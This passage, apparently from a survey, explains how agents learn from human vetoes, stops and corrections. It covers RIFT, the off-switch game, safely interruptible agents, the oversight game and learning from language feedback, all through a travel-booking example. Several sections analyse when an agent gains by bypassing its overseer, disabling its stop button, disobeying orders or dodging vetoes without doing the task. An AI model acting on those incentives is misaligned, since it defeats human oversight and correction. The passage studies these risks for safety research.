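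Avoiding vetoes can also rule out actions that the overseer never vetoes. For example, an overseer might stop a spacecraft if it sinks too fast near the ground. A steep dive from high up draws no veto at the time, but if the engine can't slow the craft before it gets low, a veto will follow, so an agent that avoids vetoes has to avoid the dive too.

### How much room vetoes leave

Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative an overseer's vetoes are by the largest difference in true reward between two points on the face, with a smaller difference meaning more informative vetoes. If the difference is at most ε, any policy the agent chooses on the face has a true reward within ε of the best one there. If the late flight is worth 1 to Ana and doing nothing is worth 0, the difference on her edge is 1, so an assistant that avoids vetoes guarantees her no more than she would have had without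 one.

At one extreme, the overseer vetoes every action except the single best one in each state. The face then shrinks to one point, and an agent that avoids vetoes does the task perfectly. But this overseer has to know the best action in every state, and she also has to press stop when the agent idles. She can't do that through permission prompts, because an idle agent doesn't ask for permission.

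At the other extreme, she vetoes one bad action in one state. With ten states and four actions in each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies that always take the same action in a given state. Her veto leaves at least 786,432 of them, however many times she repeats it.

### Avoiding vetoes and nothing else

When vetoes rule out few actions, the agent still has to choose among the rest. Many learning algorithms, including the robot-learning algorithm RLIF, which trains on interventions, add a small bonus for unpredictable actions to help the agent explore. Pronovost and colleagues prove that as the weight on this bonus shrinks toward zero, the agent behaves as if only the veto-free actions were available and the task reward were always zero.

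In the triangle, the agent books the late flight half the time and does nothing the other half. Nothing in its objective favours the booking. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) point out in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every policy is optimal under a zero reward, so the tie-breaking rule alone determines the choice. If the weight on unpredictability is too large, the agent can end up with more vetoes than it started with.

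### Adding a prior policy

The method that Pronovost and colleagues propose is Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, or RIFT. It breaks ties in favour of what the agent already tended to do. If π₀ is the prior policy and π the new one, RIFT maximises the expected value of

sum over steps t of γᵗ × [−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω × D(π(sₜ), π₀(sₜ))]

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and ω weights the penalty for moving away from them. As ω shrinks toward zero, the agent behaves as if each remaining action had a reward of log π₀(a|s), so the prior takes the place of the goal that the vetoes didn't specify.

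Suppose the assistant's prior is to book the early flight 60% of the time, book the late flight 30%, and do nothing 10%. Ana vetoes every early flight. In this one-state case, RIFT multiplies each prior probability by exp(−φ/ω) and rescales. At ω = 1, the assistant still books the early flight 36% of the time. At ω = 0.1, it almost never does, and it books the late flight 75% of the time. The odds between the late flight and doing nothing are still three to one, as they were in the prior. If the prior odds had been one to three, the assistant would book the late flight only 25% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

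In practice, the algorithm runs the agent until it finishes or the overseer stops it. It assigns a reward of −1 to the step that prompted the overseer to stop the agent and 0 to every other step, updates the policy, and repeats. It needs the prior's action probabilities but not the reward function behind them.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the new policy draws fewer vetoes than the prior, unless the prior already drew as few as possible. This doesn't guarantee a higher true reward. They also prove that if the face has at least two points, any policy a rule picks from it is worse than another point on the face under some reward function.

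### The lander that stayed in the air

RIFT was tested on three simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, running, and walking on two legs. The overseer was a program that used an optimal policy, trained on the true reward, to stop the agent whenever its action was worse than the best available one by more than a threshold B. For the lander, B was 1, 3 or 5, and a higher threshold made the stops less informative. RLIF did well when the stops were highly informative and got worse as B rose. RIFT improved on its prior across the range, and its lead over RLIF was largest with uninformative stops and a good prior.

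In another test, the overseer stopped the lander only for sinking too fast near the ground. Both methods learned to avoid stops, but RLIF did so by keeping the lander away from the ground, while RIFT landed it. Other rules covered only horizontal motion and did nothing to prevent crashes, and under those rules RIFT sometimes crashed the lander into the ground.

RIFT did more than restore the prior's behaviour. When the researchers made the rule strict enough to stop even the optimal policy, RIFT learned to descend more slowly than either that policy or the prior. It sometimes circled back for a second attempt when the first failed.

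The researchers also made the simulated overseer slow or unreliable. These are the shares of successful landings:

| Overseer | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and accurate | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps it should stop | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops 90% of good runs | 67% | 91% |
| Wrongly stops 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

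Many of the RLIF figures are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, but the gap is clear in every row except the last. Missed stops do little harm because they only make the average penalty smaller. A wrong stop also ends the run, so the agent never sees what would have come next.

The landing results depended on a useful prior. If the prior picks every action with equal probability, RIFT's objective becomes the same as RLIF's. The researchers also built a prior by training an agent from scratch on stops alone. That agent succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT did not meaningfully change the success rate, because the prior contained only what the stops had already supplied.

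The useful priors came from imitating the same optimal policy that the overseer used, so they pursued the overseer's goal with less skill. A deployed agent may lack this advantage. An assistant that learned from other travellers may book competently but make choices that don't match Ana's preferences.

Training also took 2.5 million steps, far more than anyone would want to watch.

### A stop is not the end of the task

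A learning algorithm usually values a step by adding its reward to γ times the estimated value of the next state. When a run ends for good, there is no next state, so the second term is zero. Treating an emergency stop the same way penalizes the stop far more than the designer intended.

With γ = 0.99, if each further step is worth 0.1, the rest of a long run is worth about 10. Treating the stop as an ending takes away those 10 points, on top of the intended penalty of 1. The agent will then do almost anything to avoid a stop, and the pull toward its prior has little effect.

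Pronovost and colleagues demonstrated this by setting the penalty to zero. Training should then have left the prior policy unchanged, but the agent still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT instead treats the run as cut short, so the stopped step gets −1 plus the discount factor γ times the estimated value of the next state, as if the task had continued.

### Would people stop the hovering lander?

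These experiments used only simulated overseers, and people may stop agents for different reasons. In *Q-OIL*, the robot's actions were about as good, relative to the best available action, when the eight participants intervened as when they did not. The participants tended to intervene when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. Six learning algorithms ranked in the same order with a simulated overseer that reacted to stalled progress as they did with real people. The rankings matched less well when the simulated overseer reacted to single bad actions, as the threshold B does.

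This could make human vetoes more informative than the simulated ones. Someone who intervenes when progress stalls would probably interrupt a lander that hovers, which would remove the easiest way to avoid vetoes without doing the task. But the participants in *Q-OIL* could take control and move the robot themselves, and they might have been less willing to press a button that only stopped it. Vetoes for stalled progress also depend on recent history, so a designer would have to include the last few moments in the state to fit them into the geometry.

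### What other feedback leaves undecided

Richer feedback can leave a goal undecided too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues the reward functions that each kind of feedback cannot distinguish, even with unlimited data. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question at hand. Ana's vetoes are enough if her assistant only has to avoid flights she would refuse, but not if it has to find her favourite.

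*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis of demonstrations. The last row of this table applies the same test to vetoes, which the catalogue does not cover.

| Unlimited feedback | What stays unknown | Enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations without errors | How the worse policies rank | Yes |
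| Demonstrations with errors that follow the choice formula | Nothing that affects the ranking of policies | Yes |
| Comparisons without errors | How much better one trajectory is than another | Not always |
| Comparisons with errors that follow the choice formula | Nothing that affects the ranking of policies | Yes |
| Vetoes without errors | How the acceptable trajectories rank | Not in general |

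Even error-free comparisons can be too little to decide a choice that involves chance. Say Ana prefers a direct flight to a connection, and a connection to staying at home. The assistant can't tell from that order whether to book the connection or to gamble on a standby seat on the direct flight and risk her staying at home.

Errors help because people make them more often when two options are close in value, so the error rate shows how large the difference is. This also holds for vetoes. If Ana follows the choice formula with β = 1, she vetoes a flight worth 1 to her 27% of the time and one worth 2 only 12% of the time. An assistant that proposed both often enough could work out which she prefers. Unlimited vetoes would therefore reveal how an overseer who errs in exactly this way ranks the acceptable flights, but not how a perfect overseer ranks them.

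This is of little practical use, because she makes very few mistakes about the flights she likes most. She would stop a flight worth 5 about 0.7% of the time and one worth 6 about 0.25% of the time. The assistant would have to propose each of them roughly 1,400 times to pick the better one with 95% reliability, whereas eleven direct comparisons between the two would be enough. The method also requires the assistant to know the exact form of her errors, and Skalse and colleagues warn that the same is true of comparisons.

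### When circumstances change

The "yes" entries in the table apply only while the environment stays the same. Suppose Ana books an overbooked flight with a 10% risk of losing her seat. One hypothesis is that the booking is worth 1 to her whether or not she flies, perhaps because her employer only needs proof that she tried. Another is that it is worth 2 if she flies and −8 if she doesn't. Both average 1, so she makes the same choices under either, and no number of demonstrations can show which is true. If the risk rises to 30%, the average stays at 1 under the first hypothesis but falls to −1 under the second.

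Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models of demonstrations, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can be as wrong as their measure allows after even a slight change in how the environment responds to actions. The result relies on rewards that may depend on how an action turns out, as they do for Ana's seat. It describes the worst case, and an agent with sensible assumptions may do much better.

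Rules can hide preferences as well. We can retell an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour with airline seats. Ana's employer lets her fly business class on at most three quarters of her trips, and she flies it on exactly that share. Under a choice formula like the earlier one, this would mean that business class is worth 1.1 more to her than economy if there were no rule, but with the rule it means only that the difference is at least 1.1. In their example the true difference is 2, so without the rule she would have chosen business class 88% of the time.

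Many combinations of goals and rules can explain the same demonstrated behaviour. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), methods that learn rules from demonstrations therefore generally assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of rules that explains the behaviour the reward doesn't. An agent that learns only from vetoes sees the effects of the rules but has to get the goal from somewhere else.

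### Measuring the harm

Pronovost and colleagues' measure of how informative an overseer's vetoes are requires the true reward function, so an agent can't calculate it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a measure that doesn't require that function. For each choice the agent could make, their method finds the largest loss under any reward function that fits the feedback so far. It then picks the choice for which this loss is smallest, and they call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task.

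One of the two flights from the start of this section is worth 5 and the other 1, but the assistant can't tell from Ana's vetoes which is which. If it must pick one of them, it may lose 4 whichever it picks, so the uninformativeness of her vetoes is 4. If it only has to decide between the 10:40 and no booking, the uninformativeness is 0, because booking it is better under both reward functions. The assistant could use this measure to decide when to ask Ana for more than a veto.

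### When a few vetoes are enough

An agent rarely starts with no knowledge, and a good prior can greatly reduce what it needs to learn. In the earlier count, 1,024 equally likely hypotheses required 10 bits, or at least 21 proposals at a veto rate of 10%. An assistant that has seen many other people's bookings might instead divide 90% of the probability equally among four of the hypotheses and spread the other 10% over the rest. Its uncertainty would then be about 3.3 bits, and the minimum would fall to 7 proposals. If it only needs to learn that Ana can't leave before ten, a few vetoes may be enough.

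Vetoes can also help an agent that gets its goal from a separate reward signal. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) added emergency stops to ordinary reward learning to keep the agent out of states it didn't need for the task. With fewer states to search, the agent learned up to an order of magnitude faster, but its final policy was slightly worse.

The reply to the lander that never lands is that a sensible designer would start with an agent that has some idea what landing is for. RIFT's results support this reply where the agent's prior already points toward the overseer's goal. Vetoes can then correct the prior wherever it leads to something the overseer would refuse, but they can't correct its ranking of the options she would accept. Suppose most travellers in the assistant's training data liked aisle seats, but Ana prefers the window, though never enough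 to refuse a booking over it. The assistant could book her aisle seats for years without receiving a veto.

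## How the overseer's reliability and the agent's incentives change what a veto means

An agent can learn from a veto only if it gives the overseer a chance to veto. Ana's assistant has so far always waited for her answer, but an agent that can act without asking, or disable its own stop button, needs a reason to wait. Whether it has one depends on how good the overseer's judgement is and on what the agent takes a veto to mean.

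### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice in a game where a robot moves once and a person may then respond. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

If an action is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If she knows which case holds and never errs, waiting for her decision is worth 6, because she lets the good action through and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational overseer, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out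 either way.

If she errs with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

and it beats acting only while ε is below 0.4. Bayes' rule gives the same threshold for what her veto teaches:

| Overseer's error rate | Value of waiting | Chance that a vetoed action is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 100% |
| 10% | 5 | 86% |
| 20% | 4 | 73% |
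| 40% | 2 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 40% |

If the overseer errs 40% of the time, an action she vetoes is as likely to be good as bad, so her veto no longer gives the robot a reason to stop. Her answers still carry about 0.03 bits of information, too little to change any decision. At 50%, they carry none, so the robot's beliefs don't change.

The robot can therefore learn from a veto only as much as the overseer knows, and it has reason to wait for her only if she knows more than it does. With these payoffs, a robot that believes the action is good with probability p, where p is above one half, should wait only if ε is below 1 − p. If it is 99% sure, it should wait only if she is wrong less than 1% of the time. As the robot learns from her vetoes, it grows more confident and has less reason to keep asking her. A robot that is certain what she wants will wait only if she never makes mistakes.

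Sometimes a designer would want that. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

The value of waiting also depends on which mistakes the overseer makes. It is 6 − 6f − 4m, where m is the miss rate and f is the false-veto rate from the noisy-channel formula. An overseer who approves everything has m = 1 and f = 0, so waiting for her is worth 2, the same as acting without her.

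In the original game, the person errs according to the choice formula, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

advantage of waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with the action's value, and c is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. The robot benefits from stops only to the extent that they depend on the action's value. If lightning switched the robot off at random, s would be zero and only the loss would remain.

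*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Making an agent very unsure of what a person wants may keep it deferential, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this also reduces the agent's value, because an agent with no idea what the person wants can't pick a sensible action to propose. The loss in value grows with the number of available actions. They also point out that the off switch is the agent's only source of information in their game. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

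### When the agent overrules the overseer

An agent that infers what the overseer wants will sometimes conclude that she has made a mistake. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask when the agent should act on that conclusion. They study orders, which give more information than a veto because they name an action. In their simulations, a person orders one of ten actions at each step and errs according to the choice formula. One robot always obeys, while another estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and takes the action that best fits the estimate.

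They prove that the best robot of the second kind, if its model of her is correct, never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better if she sometimes makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more this robot eventually gains by disobeying, though it also takes longer to learn her preferences.

This can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something Ana cares about. Suppose her assistant considers price and connections but not departure time. Her refusals of early flights then look random, so the assistant attributes them to carelessness and books the 6:10 flight. In the simulations, robots with missing features could do worse than the obedient robot, while robots with extra features still ended up doing better. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

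They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their experiments. For each order, it infers preferences from that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to choose the ordered action. If the robot's model is complete, they nearly always should. If they often don't, the model is probably missing features, and the robot should keep obeying.

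This test would not work with vetoes. If the weights can be positive or negative, the agent can always explain a single veto by choosing weights that make the proposal worse than doing nothing. It can notice a missing feature only by comparing answers, for example when Ana refuses one €140 flight with a connection and accepts another.

### When the agent and the overseer see different things

Even an overseer who reasons perfectly can veto a good action if she can't see what the agent sees. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an agent that has obtained some code to delete a person's files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

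| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks, and its request doesn't mention the type of code. The overseer should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0. The overall average payoff is 1. Half of her vetoes block legacy code that would have worked, so an agent that took each veto to mean the code wouldn't work would be wrong half the time.

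The pair does best when the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average payoff to 1.75. The overseer then knows that any code she is asked about is modern, so every veto she gives is correct. The agent can therefore learn different things about the code from her veto depending on when it chooses to ask.

The overseer in this example makes no errors and the agent shares her goals, yet the agent does best by bypassing her half the time. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the overseer knows everything the agent knows, or if the agent can tell her everything it sees. In this example, the agent only needs to add one word to its request, "legacy" or "modern". The average payoff then rises to 2, and she vetoes only harmful code.

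Partly improving the person's information can instead make the agent ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent should always ask if the person can see only the first digit. If she can see the whole number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but only if the agent runs one of the two types of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the agent send a few more messages can have the same effect.

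### Interruptions that teach nothing

Designers can also remove the motive to avoid vetoes by preventing the agent from learning from them. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important. If the robot could disable its stop button, it would have a reason to do that too.

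"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than as an event in its environment. Whether an agent can then ignore interruptions depends on its learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, estimate how valuable each action is in each state. Sarsa updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, so forced shutdowns lower its estimates for actions that lead to them, such as going outside. Q-learning uses the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it, so it can learn the correct values even while someone keeps overriding the agent. Sarsa needs a small change to do the same.

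The agent still has to try every action often enough to learn about it, so Orseau and Armstrong let the stop button fail with some probability early in training and reduce that probability toward zero over time. This would be dangerous for a robot near a cliff, because a failed stop could let it fall.

Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* (2017) describes the method roughly as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. The agent therefore learns nothing from the interruption. RIFT, by contrast, penalises the step that caused the stop.

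Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already written a correct reward function, so the agent has nothing left to learn about the goal from interruptions. If the designers forgot that rain ruins the boxes, a safely interruptible robot will keep going out in the rain however often people carry it back. The designers can still study the record of interruptions and rewrite the reward function, but then they, rather than the robot, have learned from the vetoes.

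### Penalty or evidence

An agent that does learn from vetoes can treat them as penalties to avoid or as evidence about what the overseer wants. In the off-switch game example, suppose the overseer never errs, and the agent gets 10 points for completing the action and loses c points if she vetoes it. Bypassing her earns 10 points. Asking earns 6 − 0.4c on average, because she has a 40% chance of vetoing the action. With a penalty of 5, asking is worth 4 points, and a larger penalty gives the agent more reason to bypass her. If it can't bypass her, a penalty of 20 makes asking worth −2, so it proposes nothing.

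An agent that cares about the action's value to the overseer, and treats her veto as evidence of that value, gets 6 from asking her and 2 from bypassing her. Preventing the veto wouldn't make a bad action any better.

| Situation | Agent that ignores vetoes | Agent that treats them as penalties | Agent that treats them as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer vetoes an action | Tries it again next time | Avoids whatever led to the veto | Revises its beliefs about what she wants |
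| It could disable the stop button | Has no learned reason to | Has a reason to | Has a reason not to, while her judgement is better than its own |
| She stops watching | Carries on as before | Can do what she would have vetoed | Still avoids what it believes she dislikes |
| She often vetoes by mistake | Is unaffected in what it learns | Gives up good actions | Gives her vetoes less weight |

Penalties have practical advantages. RIFT can learn from them without a model of the overseer, and the agent can't explain them away. An agent that treats vetoes as evidence can go wrong if its model of the overseer is wrong, as Milli and colleagues found with orders. It also has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident.

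*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them, so that they don't depend on its motives. It also calls for ways to redirect an agent mid-run without ending the whole task. These measures keep the mechanisms working, but developers still have to decide what the agent should learn when someone uses them.

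Agents can also fail to use evidence even when they have no incentive to avoid it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests agents built on six language models by interrupting them during long web tasks to add to the request, revise it or retract part of it. These interruptions described the change in words, which gave the agents more information than a veto would. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions or gave answers that didn't fit the new request.

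### Refusing in order to get a better offer

The overseers discussed so far veto a proposal only by mistake or because they expect it to be worse than doing nothing. An overseer who knows that the agent will learn from her veto and try again may also veto a proposal she likes. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies this problem in settings such as a legislature sending bills to a president, where the proposer and the vetoer want different things and the proposer doesn't know exactly what the vetoer wants.

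Suppose a hotel site runs Ana's assistant and earns more from expensive rooms. Rooms lie on a scale from 0 (no booking) to 1 (the most expensive), and the site's payoff is the position of the room she books. Ana's ideal room is at position v and is worth v to her. Any other room is worth v minus its distance from v, so she prefers any room below 2v to no booking. The site knows only that v is either 0.4 or 0.7.

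If the site could make just one offer, Ana's refusal of the room at 1 would show that her ideal is 0.4. With repeated offers, she may also refuse if her ideal is 0.7. The room at 1 is then worth 0.4 to her, but if she expects the site to come down to 0.8 after a refusal, she can wait for a room worth 0.6. In the resulting pattern, which Ali and colleagues call skimming, the site starts high and lowers its offer after each refusal.

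They also find a pattern they call leapfrogging. The site first offers a room just below 0.4. Ana accepts if that is about her ideal. If her ideal is 0.7, she refuses, although the room is worth almost 0.4 to her, and from then on the site offers only the room at 1. She takes it because the site will offer nothing better. When both sides are patient and the chance that her ideal is 0.7 is above two thirds, leapfrogging earns the site more than settling at 0.8.

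A refusal leads the site to lower its offer under skimming and to raise it under leapfrogging. Each pattern can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, and in some settings both are possible. In such cases, Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to norms. To interpret a refusal, the proposer needs to know what the vetoer expects it to do next.

Ana could have a reason to refuse acceptable offers even if the assistant had no interests of its own. She would approve either the 10:40 or the 14:15, so ordinary vetoes can't show that she prefers the 10:40. If she refuses the 14:15 because she expects a better proposal, the assistant can learn that she ranks something else higher, but only if it knows that this is why she refused. An assistant that took her refusal literally would conclude that she would rather stay at home than take the 14:15, and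 would book nothing if the 10:40 sold out.

### Choosing when to ask and when to check

These games have put no penalty on waiting for approval, but questions take up the overseer's attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets both sides limit how much of that attention is used. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask while the overseer simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or check. She can change the action or shut the agent down only if it asks and she checks. If it asks and she trusts it, the action goes ahead unexamined, so the agent learns nothing about the action from that approval.

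In the experiments, the agent and the overseer share a reward that penalises unsafe actions heavily and asking and checking slightly. In one experiment, the agent had learned a route to a goal in a simulated grid before the researchers put lava in three places along it. The overseer could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so she replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. During training, the share of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates of asking and checking fell from near 50% to 28%.

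The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email or payment services, and a vague request creates a risk. Language models with about 30 billion parameters played both the agent and the overseer. On average over ten training runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer checked at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. The agent may have more trouble coordinating with a person than with an overseer model trained alongside it.

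The agent learned when to ask by being penalized for unsafe actions, so someone had to specify beforehand which actions were unsafe. Overman and Bayati make clear that it did not try to infer the overseer's reward function. An assistant that learned this way might ask Ana about every risky payment and still not know which flight she likes.

A veto's effect on the task also depends on whether the overseer can substitute another action. Overman and Bayati prove that if each substitution reduces task performance by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10. If the overseer can only shut the agent down, the bound holds only where shutting down is nearly as good as continuing.

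Overman and Bayati also analyse a version in which the overseer shuts the agent down whenever she checks. If the agent expects to gain V by acting and she checks with probability q, asking is worth (1 − q)V to it, so it prefers to act whenever V is positive and she might check. With V = 2 and q = 0.5, asking is worth 1 and acting is worth 2. In the off-switch game, acting was also worth 2, but asking a perfect overseer was worth 6, because she stopped the agent only when the action was bad. In this version she stops it whether the action is good or bad, so a shutdown gives the agent no evidence about its proposal. Overman and Bayati still prove that if the agent stops asking because it gains by doing so, the overseer is no worse off, but they have to assume that the action is worth at least as much to her as to the agent.

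## Proofs that corrections, demonstrations and explanations teach faster

Suppose the assistant has to plan Ana's whole trip: a flight, a seat, a hotel, a ride from the airport and a restaurant for the first evening, with ten options for each. That makes 10⁵ = 100,000 possible plans, and we'll assume she wants exactly one of them. If she can only accept or refuse complete plans, the assistant may get 99,999 refusals before it finds the right one, as with the paint chart. If she also shows it the right plan when she refuses the first one, it needs only that one refusal.

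Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) analyze cases between these extremes in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In their example, an agent looks for a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps, with S options for each step. Ana's trip has the same structure, with L = 5 and S = 10. The third column leaves out constants, and the last column gives the average number of wrong plans if the assistant uses everything she tells it.

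| Feedback on a wrong plan | Difficulty grows as | For Ana's trip | Wrong plans, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the plan fails | S^L | 100,000 | about 50,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 | 22.5 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | L | 5 | 4.5 |
| The whole correct plan | constant | 1 | 1 |

The largest drop comes from a very short explanation. If Ana says that the hotel is the first thing wrong, the assistant also learns that the flight and the seat are right. It can then search five sets of ten options separately, which is 50 options in total instead of 100,000 combinations. If she also names the right hotel, the assistant has nothing left to search for at that step, so S drops out of the formula.

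This is mostly because the assistant finds it harder to predict which step Ana will name than whether she will reject the plan. It can nearly always predict that a complete plan will fail, so her first verdict has an entropy of only 0.00018 bits. If she names the first wrong step, the entropy is 0.52 bits, almost 3,000 times as much. The number of possible answers matters less. Naming the step allows six answers instead of two, counting "nothing is wrong", which raises the maximum information per answer from 1 bit to 2.6.

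### How the proofs measure difficulty

To learn from words, an agent has to check its hypotheses against them. Xu and colleagues assume that it has a hypothesis verifier, which takes a hypothesis, an action and the feedback on that action. It returns 0 if the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback and a penalty of up to 1 if it isn't. A wrong hypothesis can still pass this check, just as a program with bugs can pass a software test.

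For example, a coin may land heads 0%, 10% or 50% of the time. The agent guesses heads and is told "match", so the verifier rules out 0% but not 10% or 50%. If the agent had missed and also been told that the coin seems to favour tails, it could have ruled out 50%.

The difficulty of a learning problem then depends on how long the agent can keep meeting actions whose reward it can't predict. An action in a sequence is new if two hypotheses fit the feedback on all the earlier actions but disagree about its reward by more than a chosen tolerance. The transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is new. When Ana only passes or fails complete plans, nearly every untried plan is new, however many the assistant has tried. After a demonstration, no plan is new, because every hypothesis that fits the demonstration predicts the same rewards.

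Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX, which discards hypotheses that fit the feedback poorly and tries the action with the highest predicted reward under any remaining hypothesis. Over T attempts, its total loss compared with always taking the best action grows at most as T^(3/4) times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of the hypothesis set. The average loss per attempt therefore shrinks toward zero as T grows.

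Their general result is that the transfer eluder dimension for learning from words is no larger than the corresponding measure for learning from numerical rewards, provided the verifier can detect every difference in reward between hypotheses. Intuitively, the agent could recover the reward from the words and ignore the rest. We can apply the result to vetoes by counting an approval as a reward of 1 and a veto as 0. By this measure, any feedback that reveals whether Ana would approve is no harder to learn from than her vetoes.

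This guarantee doesn't cover all rich feedback. If Ana says she prefers one hotel to another, the assistant still doesn't know whether she would accept either.

### What the guarantee requires

The agent has to interpret the feedback correctly. If Ana writes "too early" about the hotel's check-out time and the assistant thinks she means the flight, it may discard the right hypothesis. The true hypothesis must also be among those the agent considers. Robots had trouble with this same requirement when their models of a person left out a feature.

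Xu and colleagues allow for some noise as long as the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one. Systematic misreadings don't cancel out the way occasional ones do. If the verifier's average error is Δ, the bound allows an extra loss of order √Δ that persists however long the agent learns. An error of 0.01 could therefore add about 0.1 to the loss on each attempt, up to a constant factor.

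The transfer eluder dimension also isn't a lower bound on difficulty. Suppose Ana always names the best plan but reveals nothing about what the others are worth to her. The dimension can then be infinite because the agent never learns those values, even though it doesn't need them to choose the best plan. HELiX handles this case by checking whether one action is best under every remaining hypothesis and, if so, taking it.

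A large dimension therefore doesn't by itself prove that an agent learns slowly from vetoes. For Ana's trip, the proof is simply that each refusal eliminates one of 100,000 plans. The HELiX experiments don't prove this either, because they used Battleship and Minesweeper to compare ways of using the same feedback, not different kinds of feedback.

### When a veto gives partial credit

The assistant can propose one step at a time instead of a complete plan. If it starts with the flight, Ana will veto at most nine flights before it knows the right one. It can then do the same for the seat, the hotel and the rest. This takes at most 45 vetoes and 22.5 on average, exactly as many as when she explains each veto of a complete plan by naming the first wrong step.

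An emergency stop can work in the same way. If Ana halts the assistant as soon as it makes its first wrong booking, the assistant can infer from the timing which booking was wrong. If she reacts late, it must again guess which step was wrong.

Both methods require her to judge each step without seeing the later ones. She may not be able to if, say, the right flight depends on which hotels still have rooms.

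A more tolerant overseer also narrows the gap. If Ana accepts any plan with at most two wrong choices out of five, a random plan passes 0.86% of the time, so the assistant finds one she accepts after about 117 proposals on average. That plan usually has exactly two wrong choices. The assistant can then change one choice at a time, and if Ana vetoes the change, the original choice was right. A similar test finds the correct options for the two wrong choices, and the whole search takes roughly 130 proposals instead of 50,000.

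The exponential gap therefore requires that the overseer judge only complete plans and give a nearly right plan the same refusal as a hopeless one. An agent that submits a long piece of work for a single verdict may face these conditions.

### Adding counterexamples to yes and no

Learning theorists knew of gaps like this long before language models. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies a learner that has to identify an unknown set, such as all the trips Ana would accept. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one item belongs to the set, much as an agent does with a permission prompt. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a description of the whole set. If the description is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, an item that the description misclassifies.

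Suppose Ana accepts a trip if it is direct and refundable, or if it leaves after ten and includes a bag. Rules of this type list several alternatives, each of which requires certain features and forbids none. Angluin gives an algorithm that learns them as follows:

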